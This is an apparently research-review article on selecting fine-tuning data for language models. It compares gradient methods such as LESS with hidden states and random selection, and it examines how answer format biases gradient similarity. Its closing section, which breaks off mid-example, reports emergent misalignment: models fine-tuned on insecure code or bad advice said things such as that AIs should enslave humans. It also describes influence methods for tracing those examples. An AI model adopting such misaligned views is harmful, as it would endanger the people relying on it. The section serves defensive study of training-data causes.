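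In tests with newer models and a different data pool, LESS gradients with round-robin remained the best choice on most tasks across Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. But gradient distance predicted performance on BBH and Codex less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had especially long pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B did better without fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected subsets. Either the pool contained little that the model hadn't already learned, or its pretraining data had included the test questions.

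The ranking of the methods depended on the pool they selected from. Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, code and precise instructions. On this pool, hidden states and embeddings often matched or outperformed gradients on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, but gradients stayed ahead on TyDiQA for every model. No selection rule was consistently best, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets.

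SmolLM and SmolLM2, with only 135 million parameters each, selected data for Llama-2-7B that worked as well as or better than random data on all five tasks. At larger budgets, small models' selections outperformed Llama-2-7B's own on three of the five. Pythia-160M's selections did no better than random data on several tasks, so size isn't the only factor. These results suggest that a developer can select good data without precisely estimating how a training step would affect the model they're training.

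### Why the advantage over random selection shrinks

As the budget grows, relevant examples eventually run out, and selection has less advantage over random sampling. Suppose 2,000 examples in a pool of 200,000 are useful for the target task. A random sample would then be 1% useful on average, whatever the budget. A perfect method would select only useful examples with a budget of 1,000, but at most 20% of its selection could be useful with a budget of 10,000, and at most 2% with a budget of 100,000. If the budget covers the whole pool, every method selects the same data.

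Nayak and colleagues also derive a formal limit on the advantage. They measure how far apart two datasets are by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance that the points of one dataset must move to match the other. Let $D$ be the pool and $Q$ the target set. Let $R$ be a random sample of $B$ examples, drawn with replacement, and $S^*$ the subset of size $B$ that is closest to $Q$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the difference in test loss satisfies

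$$L(\theta_R)-L(\theta_{S^*})\le C\left(C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}}+W_1(D,Q)+W_1(S^*,Q)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two pool examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions (at least three), and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants.

The proof first shows that the test losses from training on two datasets differ by at most $C$ times the distance between the datasets. It then bounds the distance from $R$ to $S^*$ by the sum of the distances from $R$ to the pool, from the pool to the targets, and from the targets to $S^*$. Finally, the two terms containing $B$ follow because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely.

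The first step assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. It also assumes that the test loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, and that an example's gradient changes at a limited rate as the example changes. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, so the result suggests what might happen with language models but doesn't guarantee it.

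Even under these assumptions, the formula explains little of the shrinkage. LESS gradients have 8,192 dimensions, and raising $B$ from 500 to 10,000 lowers $B^{-1/8192}$ by only 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues note that the effective dimension could be much lower, and with ten dimensions the same increase would lower the term by 26%. The square-root term falls by 78%, but the distance from the pool to the targets doesn't depend on $B$. When the budget covers the whole pool, there is nothing left to select, yet the formula's upper limit on the advantage is still at least $2C\,W_1(D,Q)$, so it doesn't prove that the advantage disappears.

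On MMLU-Pro, the gap in loss between LESS-based and random selection narrowed as the budget grew, and how fast it narrowed depended on the selection rule.

### Hidden states on larger pools

Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from a pool of 5.8 million. They trained Llama-2-7B on the selected examples. They used round-robin for every method that compares examples with targets, including LESS. The table gives the results for the smaller pool. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source dataset. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of open-ended answers.

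| Task | Random | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 17.2 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex | 27.0 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD | 83.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 18.4 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

RDS+ leads LESS by 2.2 points on average, but by only about 0.6 points without Codex, where LESS did much worse than random selection. Codex has just 148 test problems, and the LESS and RDS+ results each come from a single run. LESS has a large lead on TyDiQA, the task on which Nayak and colleagues found gradients most reliable. The table is therefore stronger evidence that hidden states can compete with gradients than that they are better.

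A stronger argument for hidden states is that they work at larger scale. LESS needed too much compute for Ivison and colleagues to run it on the 5.8 million examples. RDS+, which uses hidden states, improved from 46.4 to 50.5 when selecting from this larger pool, mainly through gains on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Random selection and several other methods didn't improve.

A further experiment used a single selection of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. The model trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture. It also did about as well as a model trained on the whole pool. RDS+ stayed ahead of balanced random selection even with millions of examples, so selecting many examples doesn't remove the advantage if the pool is much larger. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from a newer pool, however,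 the lead over balanced random selection was only 1.4 points.

### Two studies in which LESS did no better than random

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion about data selection in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. (The lead author is Tingyu Xia, not the Mengzhou Xia who led the LESS study.) They selected 10,000 examples each from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They made five random selections for comparison and averaged results over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

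| Pool | Model | Five random selections | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama-3-8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 |
| WildChat | Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 |
| WildChat | Llama-3-8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 |

In three of the four settings, LESS did worse than every random selection. The largest gap comes mainly from maths. After training on LESS's selection from WildChat, Qwen2-7B scored 60.5 on GSM8K, compared with at least 80.4 after training on random data and 72.4 before fine-tuning.

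But Tingyu Xia and colleagues wanted a generally capable model in this experiment, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its targets instead of examples of a specific task. A subset that suits those targets should resemble the pool, as a random sample already does. The result is a good reason not to use LESS without a specific target, but it is weak evidence about how well LESS works with one.

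General measures of quality have similar trouble beating random selection. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a gradient-free test on 62,562 reasoning examples. Training on the quarter with the best-structured reasoning gave an average score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random quarter. The researchers had predicted a gain of more than two points.

Jiao and colleagues did use specific targets, and LESS still did not outperform random selection. They selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 in the Tülu 3 pool, the successor to Tülu 2's, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them with LoRA.

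| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three runs | 59.4 to 60.9 | 59.1 to 60.1 | 65.3 to 66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Plain gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Hidden states, last token | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |

RDS+ was above the random range on MMLU and slightly above it on BBH. LESS was within the range on MMLU and GSM8K and below it on BBH. However, to save computation, Jiao and colleagues ran a reduced version of LESS with one checkpoint. Xia and colleagues used four and found that using only one lowered their average by 1.5 points.

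### Why the comparisons disagree

The next table lists the average difference from random selection in each comparison. A range means the difference depends on the random baseline used.

| Pool | Selected | Trained model | LESS | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS experiments, 270,000 | 13,500 | Llama-2-7B | +3.3 | −3.2 |
| Tülu 2 sample, 200,000 | 10,000 | Llama-2-7B | +2.0 to +3.3 | +4.2 to +5.5 |
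| Tülu 3 sample, 200,000 | 10,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, 1 million | 10,000 | Llama-3-8B | −2.2 | not tested |
| WildChat, 440,000 | 10,000 | Llama-3-8B | +0.2 | not tested |

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. LESS had a clear advantage with Llama-2-7B and none with the newer Llama models. After training on random data, Llama-2-7B scored 17.2 on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B scored about 60. A model that already has most of the relevant skills gains less from well-chosen examples. But the pools and the versions of LESS also differed, and Nayak and colleagues still found gains on several newer models when they used round-robin.

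**The hidden-state method** also differed. Xia and colleagues used last-token activations with LESS's selection rule, while Ivison and colleagues used RDS+, which averages over all the tokens, with round-robin selection. When Jiao and colleagues tested both kinds of hidden states with the same selection rule, RDS+ was ahead by only 0.9 points on average. The change from −3.2 to at least +4.2 therefore seems too large to come from the averaging alone. The selection rule and the pool probably matter too.

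The apparent gain on a single task can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. On AlpacaEval, Ivison and colleagues' two random baselines scored 18.4 and 33.2, so LESS gained 19.5 points over the first but only 4.7 over the second. The model without fine-tuning is another useful baseline. In Tingyu Xia and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2-7B scored 70.2 on MMLU before fine-tuning, higher than after training on any of the selected subsets.

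Length may explain some of the advantage of hidden states. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS selected shorter examples than hidden states or embeddings did for all five tasks, and they suspect that the longer examples helped the other two methods at larger budgets. Tingyu Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples and selected from each group by length. Llama-3-8B averaged 56.2 when trained on examples selected this way from OpenHermes and 55.5 with those from WildChat, about 3.2 and 2.2 points above random selection, but Qwen2-7B didn't benefit. A comparison between gradients and hidden states should therefore control for length before concluding that either finds more relevant content.

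### Lower loss without higher accuracy

Xia and colleagues list the gap between loss and accuracy as a limitation of LESS and point out that it matters most when the model has to write long answers.

The loss counts every token of the reference answer equally, but often only a few tokens determine whether the answer is right. Suppose the reference solution to a maths problem has nine tokens of explanation and one token with the final number. Two models give these tokens the following probabilities:

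| | Each explanation token | Correct number | Most likely wrong number | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

Model B has a much lower loss because it predicts the wording better, but it would write the wrong number. Training data that teaches the usual wording of the answers can therefore get a high influence score without making the model better at the problems. How well gradient similarity predicts the loss is a separate question from how much of that similarity comes from the form of an answer.

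A change in loss may also leave the model's answer unchanged. If training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but a model that picks the most likely option was already right. In a two-option question, raising the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.20 but corrects a wrong answer.

The developer also computes the loss on each token of the reference answer while giving the model the correct tokens before it. At test time, the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens, which may contain a mistake. Training on reference answers doesn't necessarily teach it to avoid or correct such mistakes. A correct solution that differs from the reference can also have a high loss.

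Finally, the target examples are few and may also appear in the test prompts. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, the prompt for every GSM8K test question includes the eight GSM8K targets as worked examples, so the model already sees what an answer should look like. Training on data that mainly teaches the same thing could lower the target loss considerably but add little to accuracy.

Target loss can still be a useful guide, because in Nayak and colleagues' first experiment, smaller gradient distance went with both lower loss and better performance on most tasks. But a developer should compare selection methods by accuracy on separate questions, not by target loss.

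### Selecting problems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and a reward indicates which ones succeeded. This lets researchers base an influence score directly on accuracy. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models on problems with checkable answers.

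For each problem $x$, the model writes $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$, each with a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the average reward $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$. The problem's policy gradient is then

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

If one of four answers is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A step along $g$ therefore makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

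GradAlign averages the policy gradients of a small set of target problems and scores each training problem by the cosine similarity between its gradient and this average. It trains on the highest-scoring problems, then recomputes all the gradients with the updated model, so unlike LESS, it doesn't depend on old warm-up checkpoints.

Yang and colleagues prove that without the division by $s$, and under some further simplifications, the expected policy gradient equals the gradient of the model's probability of solving the problem. To first order, the inner product of two such gradients then estimates how much training on one problem raises expected accuracy on another. Dividing by $s$ preserves the direction of each problem's expected gradient, but it can change the direction of the average over several target problems because it weights them differently. With many attempts, a problem the model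 solves 10% of the time gets about 1.7 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

They compared GradAlign with random selection, with LearnAlign (which compares training problems' gradients with each other and uses no target set) and with a simple rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time. They tested three kinds of difficult pool:

| Pool | Random | Half-solved problems | LearnAlign | GradAlign |
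|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the problems have random rewards | 37.2 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Only 12% of the problems match the target task | 10.4 | 15.2 | 28.2 | 34.0 |
| Uncurated problems from the web | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 47.1 |

In the first pool, Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips and tested Qwen3-8B on competition maths. The coin flips made it look as if the model solved the affected problems about half the time, so these problems made up 82% of what the simple rule selected at the start. They made up only 18% of GradAlign's first selection, but 30% by step 100.

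In the second pool, the target task was Countdown, a number game, and 93% of the problems in GradAlign's first selection were Countdown problems. Much of the improvement here comes from recognising the right kind of problem, which a developer could also do using source labels.

The third pool is closest to ordinary practice, and the gain there was much smaller. GradAlign beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points, ranging from 0.2 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, to 4.2 on the AMC 2023 maths competition. This is similar to the gains from LESS in supervised fine-tuning. The large gains seem to depend on a pool in which most of the data is irrelevant or misleading.

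The table compares models after the same number of training steps, but GradAlign needs about 65% more computation than training without selection. In the third pool, the performance of random selection started to fall after step 120, so more steps wouldn't necessarily have helped it catch up.

The target set can be small. With 10, 30 and 100 target problems, models trained on GradAlign's selections scored 32.7, 32.1 and 34.0 on Countdown, well above random selection each time. In the experiment with random rewards, a model trained directly on the target problems, from AMC 2022, did better on those problems than GradAlign's model but worse on the held-out competitions. The targets must still represent the task the developer cares about. Yang and colleagues warn that using general-knowledge questions as targets for a maths competition would select the wrong problems.

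## Answer format and task content in gradient similarity

Two fine-tuning examples tend to have similar gradients when their answers have the same form, such as a single letter or a line of JSON, even if they come from unrelated tasks. In the most direct test so far, examples of the same task had unrelated gradients when their answers took different forms. LESS also tends to select examples with the target's answer format, though format explains only part of what it selects. Matching on format can help, because a model often has to learn the format to do well on a benchmark, but it makes a high similarity score weak evidence that two examples require the same skill.

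### The Bengali example

Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that need the same reasoning as the target. Their main illustration is a Bengali example from TyDiQA, which gives a passage about the history of Bengal and asks when Bengal was divided. The answer is 1905. BM25 selected a Bengali exercise in filling in a missing word, and hidden-state similarity selected a hateful Bengali post to classify as personal or not. LESS selected an example in English with the same kind of task, answering a question from a passage. The passage is about quantum computers, and the question asks in which year someone showed that they were possible. The answer is 1998.

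But both answers are also years. The loss covers only the answer, so the gradients might match simply because both examples train the model to write a year. Xia and colleagues' other illustrations have the same problem. For an MMLU question about place value, LESS chose a question about multiplying ratios. Both are multiple-choice questions in elementary maths, and the answer to both is option A. For a BBH question about whether a sentence on basketball is plausible, it chose a true-or-false question whose answer argues, doubtfully, that peanuts are legumes and therefore vegetables. Both answers give a verdict with a short justification.

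LESS selected most of its training data for MMLU from FLAN V2, which Xia and colleagues found intuitive because MMLU uses a multiple-choice format. Format and task content are correlated in this data, so the selections alone can't show which one gradient similarity depends on.

Earlier work had given some evidence that answer format affects gradient similarity. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering "True" or "False". To isolate the format, they shuffled the answers to make them unrelated to the questions. Before fine-tuning, the gradients from the real and the shuffled answers had a cosine similarity close to 1, so at first the model was mostly learning to write "True" or "False". After 400 steps, the similarity had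 fallen to about 0.2, and the model also answered nearly every question in an unrelated quiz with "True" or "False".

This suggests that format matters less once the model has learned it. LESS might benefit from this, since it computes gradients after a warm-up. But the experiment used a single dataset with a single format, while data selection compares examples from different datasets.

### Separating format from task

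Kim and colleagues separated the two factors in September 2026 by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats. They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (maths), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). They wrote each in seven formats, which fall into three classes:

- **Binary judgement:** True/False or Yes/No.
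- **Choice among four options:** labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured text:** an answer in JSON.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and compressed it to 16,384 numbers. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that shared answer words couldn't make gradients similar through those parameters. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets and corrected the result for noise.

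| Task | Format class | Corrected cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | About 0.4 |
| Same | Different | About 0 |
| Different | Different | −0.001 on average, 0.03 at most |

The last row, which covers 280 pairs of datasets, is the baseline for unrelated datasets. Based on it, Kim and colleagues treat values within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. By this measure, the gradients of maths problems answered with "True" or "False" are no more aligned with those of maths problems answered in JSON than with those of trivia questions answered in JSON.

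Format had more effect on gradient similarity than task in all eight models tested, which came from four families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The same was true at ten pretraining checkpoints each of OLMo and Pythia, and after each stage of OLMo's post-training. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to remove this difference, although Kim and colleagues did not repeat the measurement after a LESS warm-up.

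The measure averages over all pairs of examples. When it compares two versions of one benchmark, at most one pair in 64 involves the same question, so any similarity specific to a question has little effect on the average. The result shows that maths problems in general don't have similar gradients across formats, but two closely related maths problems still might.

### The correction for noise

The raw similarities are very small because most of each gradient is specific to its own example. Kim and colleagues assume that each gradient in dataset $A$, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\mu_A$ common to the whole dataset plus independent noise $\eta_i$:

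$$g_i=\sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A+\sqrt{1-c_A}\,\eta_i$$

The coherence $c_A$ is the average cosine similarity between two different examples in the dataset. When we compare examples from datasets $A$ and $B$, the noise averages out, and the expected similarity is

$$\hat c(A,B)=\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}\,\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)$$

Dividing the average similarity between two datasets by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are their coherences, gives the similarity of their common directions. If the average similarity is 0.024 and the coherences are 0.04 and 0.09, the divisor is $\sqrt{0.04\times0.09}=0.06$ and the corrected value is 0.024 / 0.06 = 0.4. Without the correction, these datasets would look almost unrelated, and noise in any dataset would make it seem less related to others. The division also magnifies errors, so measuring 0.020 instead of 0.024 would lower the result from 0.4 to 0.33.

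Although the corrected value here is 0.4, the similarity between two individual examples is still 0.024. LESS gives values in between, because it compares each candidate with the average gradient of a subtask's target examples. With five targets from dataset $B$, the expected similarity to a candidate from $A$ rises to about 0.046, and with very many targets it would approach 0.08. Averaging strengthens whatever the targets have in common, which in Kim and colleagues' data is mainly the answer format.

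### The formats that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also examined the training subsets that Xia and colleagues had released, which contain 13,533 examples for each target task and random seed. They sorted the answers by format using a set of rules, which agreed with hand-assigned labels in 27 of 30 cases. Enrichment is a format's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool. The last column is the enrichment multiplied by the pool share.

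| Target task | Its answer format | Share of pool | Enrichment | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

For every task, the target's own format was the most enriched of these three, and this held for all three seeds. The figure for BBH depends on how the format is defined, because only 6% of the CoT dataset matched the rules for written-out reasoning. When Kim and colleagues counted the whole dataset as written-out reasoning, the enrichment fell from 2.4 to 1.7, which was still the highest for BBH.

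The last column shows that LESS doesn't select by format alone. The pool contains about 2,400 examples with letter answers, and the MMLU budget was large enough to include them all, but LESS selected fewer than one in five. Most of the MMLU selection consists of examples with other short answers, while those with long answers appear at only 0.2 times their pool share. Some of the apparent preference for format could therefore be the score's bias towards short answers.

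### The same meaning in different words

Wording can also affect gradient similarity more than meaning does when it is part of what the model learns to predict. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared gradients for reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Averaged over nine base models, the two versions of a problem had a gradient similarity of 0.35, while unrelated problems in Standard American English had 0.57. Randomly swapping about 5% of a problem's characters also reduced its gradient similarity to the original below that of unrelated problems, to 0.50.

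Yang computed the loss on the whole text, so the wording of the problem affected the gradient directly. In instruction tuning, the loss is computed only on the answer, so the wording of the question probably matters less. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmark and may have had a similar layout.

*GradientSpace* (2025) similarly found that, across 500 pairs of sentences, similarity in a text-embedding model hardly predicted gradient similarity in Llama-2-7B. The paper takes this as evidence that gradients capture how a model learns, while similarity in meaning does not. But the result would be the same if gradients mostly reflected the sentences' form.

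### Distractors that copy the format

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that format can also hide the data that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In some runs they added an equal number of distractors, which copied the format of the test questions but described irrelevant functions.

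TRAK, which compresses gradients and corrects for curvature, found the right document about 90% of the time when there was one document per fact and no distractors. With distractors, its recall fell to almost zero, regardless of the number of documents per fact. The curvature-based EK-FAC also did worse with distractors, and every other gradient method had recall below 0.35 even without them. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive words.

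Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$. They compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction but has a different length:

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once the model has learned a fact, it assigns a high probability $p$ to each token that states it. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is then much shorter than the gradient of the token's log-odds: 1% of its length at $p=0.99$, compared with half at $p=0.5$. The few tokens that contain the fact therefore contribute little to the document's average gradient, which mostly reflects the rest of the text.

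With 50 documents per fact and distractors, the plain inner product found 1% of the right documents. Scoring only each document's ten most influential tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds instead of the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. So the gradients contained information about content, but the loss and the averaging over tokens had obscured it. These results are for facts that the model had already learned. The gain could be smaller when a developer selects new data, because the model may not yet predict those examples confidently.

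Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, attribute the problem to using individual target examples, whose gradients depend on their wording. They replace the target's loss with a measure of how strongly the model's activations point in a direction that represents a concept, such as sycophancy. The developer can then look for data that strengthens the concept rather than data that makes one response more likely.

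Gradient scores can also generalise beyond exact wording. *Under the Influence* examined the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each grammatical pattern. For words that need a negation, about 30% of the retrieved sentences with the pattern used a different word from the test sentence, such as "ever" instead of "anymore". The figure was 11% for "there" with a quantifier, and under 3% for reflexive pronouns and question word order. Most matches therefore used the same word as the test sentence. These scores were for pretraining sentences and included a correction for curvature, so they don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues' results.

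### When matching the format helps

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. A model that reasons correctly but never states its answer in the expected form gets no credit, as seems to have happened in some of the earlier experiments with LESS. If the deployed model must always answer with a letter or in JSON, the developer may want scores that favor examples in that format. Kim and colleagues don't dispute the measured gains, but they object to the claim that the scores identify shared skills.

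The experiment also covers a narrow range of data. All five benchmarks are English question answering, and JSON is the only structured text. None of the formats includes written-out reasoning, which would put much of the task's content in the answer. When the answer is a single letter, the loss covers little besides the format, so it isn't surprising that format dominates the gradient. The result may be weaker for long answers, which make up most of the LESS pool.

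Kim and colleagues also did not retrain any models, so they showed what gradients have in common but not whether a selection less influenced by format would train a better model.

### Looking for layers that ignore wording

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, did train models on data selected in a way that is less sensitive to wording. Their method, CIGA, starts with five versions of each target example that differ only in wording or layout. For each layer $l$ of the model, it measures the average length of the Adam update, $\mu_l$, and how much the update varies between versions, $\sigma_l$. It puts both on a common scale across layers and picks the layer with the highest value of

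$$S_l=\hat\mu_l-0.7\,\hat\sigma_l$$

CIGA then compares gradients at that layer only and combines the resulting ranking with one from a text-embedding model.

To test stability, Gu and colleagues selected 5% of the pool with each of the five versions and measured the overlap between the selections. The table gives the number of examples in both selections as a percentage of those in either, averaged over all pairs of versions.

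| Target task | Llama-2-7B, LESS | Llama-2-7B, CIGA | Qwen3-4B, LESS | Qwen3-4B, CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4 | 42.4 | 62.8 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | 62.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 68.1 |
| BBH | 68.9 | 71.9 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K | 46.1 | 52.0 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| HellaSwag | 22.6 | 49.3 | 18.5 | 36.6 |
| Average | 48.2 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 48.7 |

On Qwen3-4B, rewording the GSM8K prompts changed LESS's selection so much that the overlap was 13.3, which means the two selections shared only about 23% of their examples. CIGA was more stable in nine of the ten cases. Its averages were still 56.4 and 47.0 without the text-embedding model, so most of the improvement came from the choice of layer. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network.

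The gains in accuracy were smaller. Llama-2-7B averaged 47.8 over the five tasks when trained on CIGA's selections, compared with 46.4 for LESS and 45.7 for random data. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 73.4, 73.0 and 72.4, and the difference between CIGA and LESS was not statistically significant. Gu and colleagues chose the weight of 0.7 based on results on TyDiQA, one of the five test tasks. With that weight, CIGA scored 56.2 on TyDiQA using Llama-2-7B, but the other weights they tried gave 54.3 to 54.8, about the same as LESS's 54.7.

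A stable selection isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that always chose the same data would have an overlap of 100%. Gu and colleagues seem to have used the same five versions to choose the layer and to measure the overlap, so CIGA might do less well with new wordings. The versions change the instructions and labels such as "Answer:" but not the answer itself, so CIGA may still be sensitive to the kind of change that Kim and colleagues tested.

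### Checking a ranking for format effects

A developer can test for this by rewriting the target examples in another answer format and scoring the pool again. For a multiple-choice task, the new answer could be the text of the correct option instead of its letter. With LESS, this takes little computation because the developer can reuse the stored table.

Suppose the target task is maths and the budget is two examples. The scores below are invented to show how to read the result.

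| Candidate | Score, letter targets | Score, written-out targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, letter answer | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Maths, written-out answer | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.165 |
| History, letter answer | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| History, written-out answer | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.115 |

With letter targets, the selection contains the two candidates with letter answers, and with written-out targets, it contains the other two. The ranking therefore mostly follows format. But maths still scores higher than history within each format, so the scores also reflect the task. Averaging the two columns would select both maths examples. No study discussed here has tested whether this improves accuracy, and averaging would make little sense if the model only needs to answer with letters.

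Real selections will rarely be this clear, because some of the change will come from noise. To estimate that noise, the developer should also replace the targets with different examples in the original format and measure how much the selection changes. The change after reformatting suggests an effect of format only if it is clearly larger.

A developer could also use Wang and colleagues' method and shuffle the answers among the targets, which keeps the format but breaks the link between question and answer. If the ranking barely changes, it can't depend much on whether the target answers are correct. Rewriting the pool examples instead of the targets would test the same thing, but every rewritten example needs a new gradient, so a developer would probably do this only for a sample.

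These checks show what the ranking depends on, but not whether selecting data with it helps. To find that out, the developer needs to train another model on a random subset with the same mix of answer formats and lengths as the selected data. If this model does as well as the one trained on the selected data, the developer could have chosen examples by format and length alone.

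## Finding the fine-tuning examples that cause misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on data that is bad in one narrow way, such as wrong career advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Developers can use influence scores to find the training examples that contribute most to this behaviour, and a model retrained without them behaves somewhat better. But most of the low-scoring examples in a bad dataset are still harmful to train on. If the harmful data is easy to recognise and the developer can do without all of it, an ordinary harmfulness classifier is probably enough.

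### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. They then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

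Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intent that the answers seem to express, not just to their content. This makes the data hard to filter by content, because whether the code is harmful depends on the context.

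Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found this effect with several synthetic datasets, which OpenAI generated by having its models give incorrect information on particular topics. The paper also found directions in the model's activations that correspond to a "misaligned persona". If fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a persona, an example about careers could affect how the model answers a question about medicine.

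### A target gradient for a behaviour

The target gradient for a benchmark question comes from the loss on its reference answer. A behaviour such as giving harmful advice has no reference answer, because a model can do it in many different ways. A developer could use one of the model's bad responses as the target, but much of that response's gradient would reflect features it shares with good responses, such as being advice in English.

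Paulo and colleagues instead contrast bad responses with good ones. For each question $x$, the misaligned model writes ten completions $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$, and another language model rates each from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). If $s_k$ is the rating of completion $k$ and $\bar s$ is the average rating for that question, we can write the question's part of the target gradient as

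$$g(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}(\bar s-s_k)\,\nabla\ell(y_k\mid x;\theta)$$

Completions with below-average ratings get positive weights and the others get negative ones. Training on an example whose gradient points along $g$ therefore makes the bad completions more likely relative to the good ones. The weights add up to zero, so any component shared by all the gradients for a question cancels out.

Suppose a model writes only four completions, with ratings of 1, 1, 8 and 8. The average is 4.5, so the weights are 3.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −3.5. Let the first entry of each gradient stand for writing advice in English and the second for harmful content, with gradients of (10, 1) for the bad completions and (10, −1) for the good ones. The weighted sum is (0, 14), which has no English-advice part left. This changes which training example scores higher:

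| Training example | Gradient | Cosine with one bad completion | Cosine with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | (5, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bad advice | (1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.71 |

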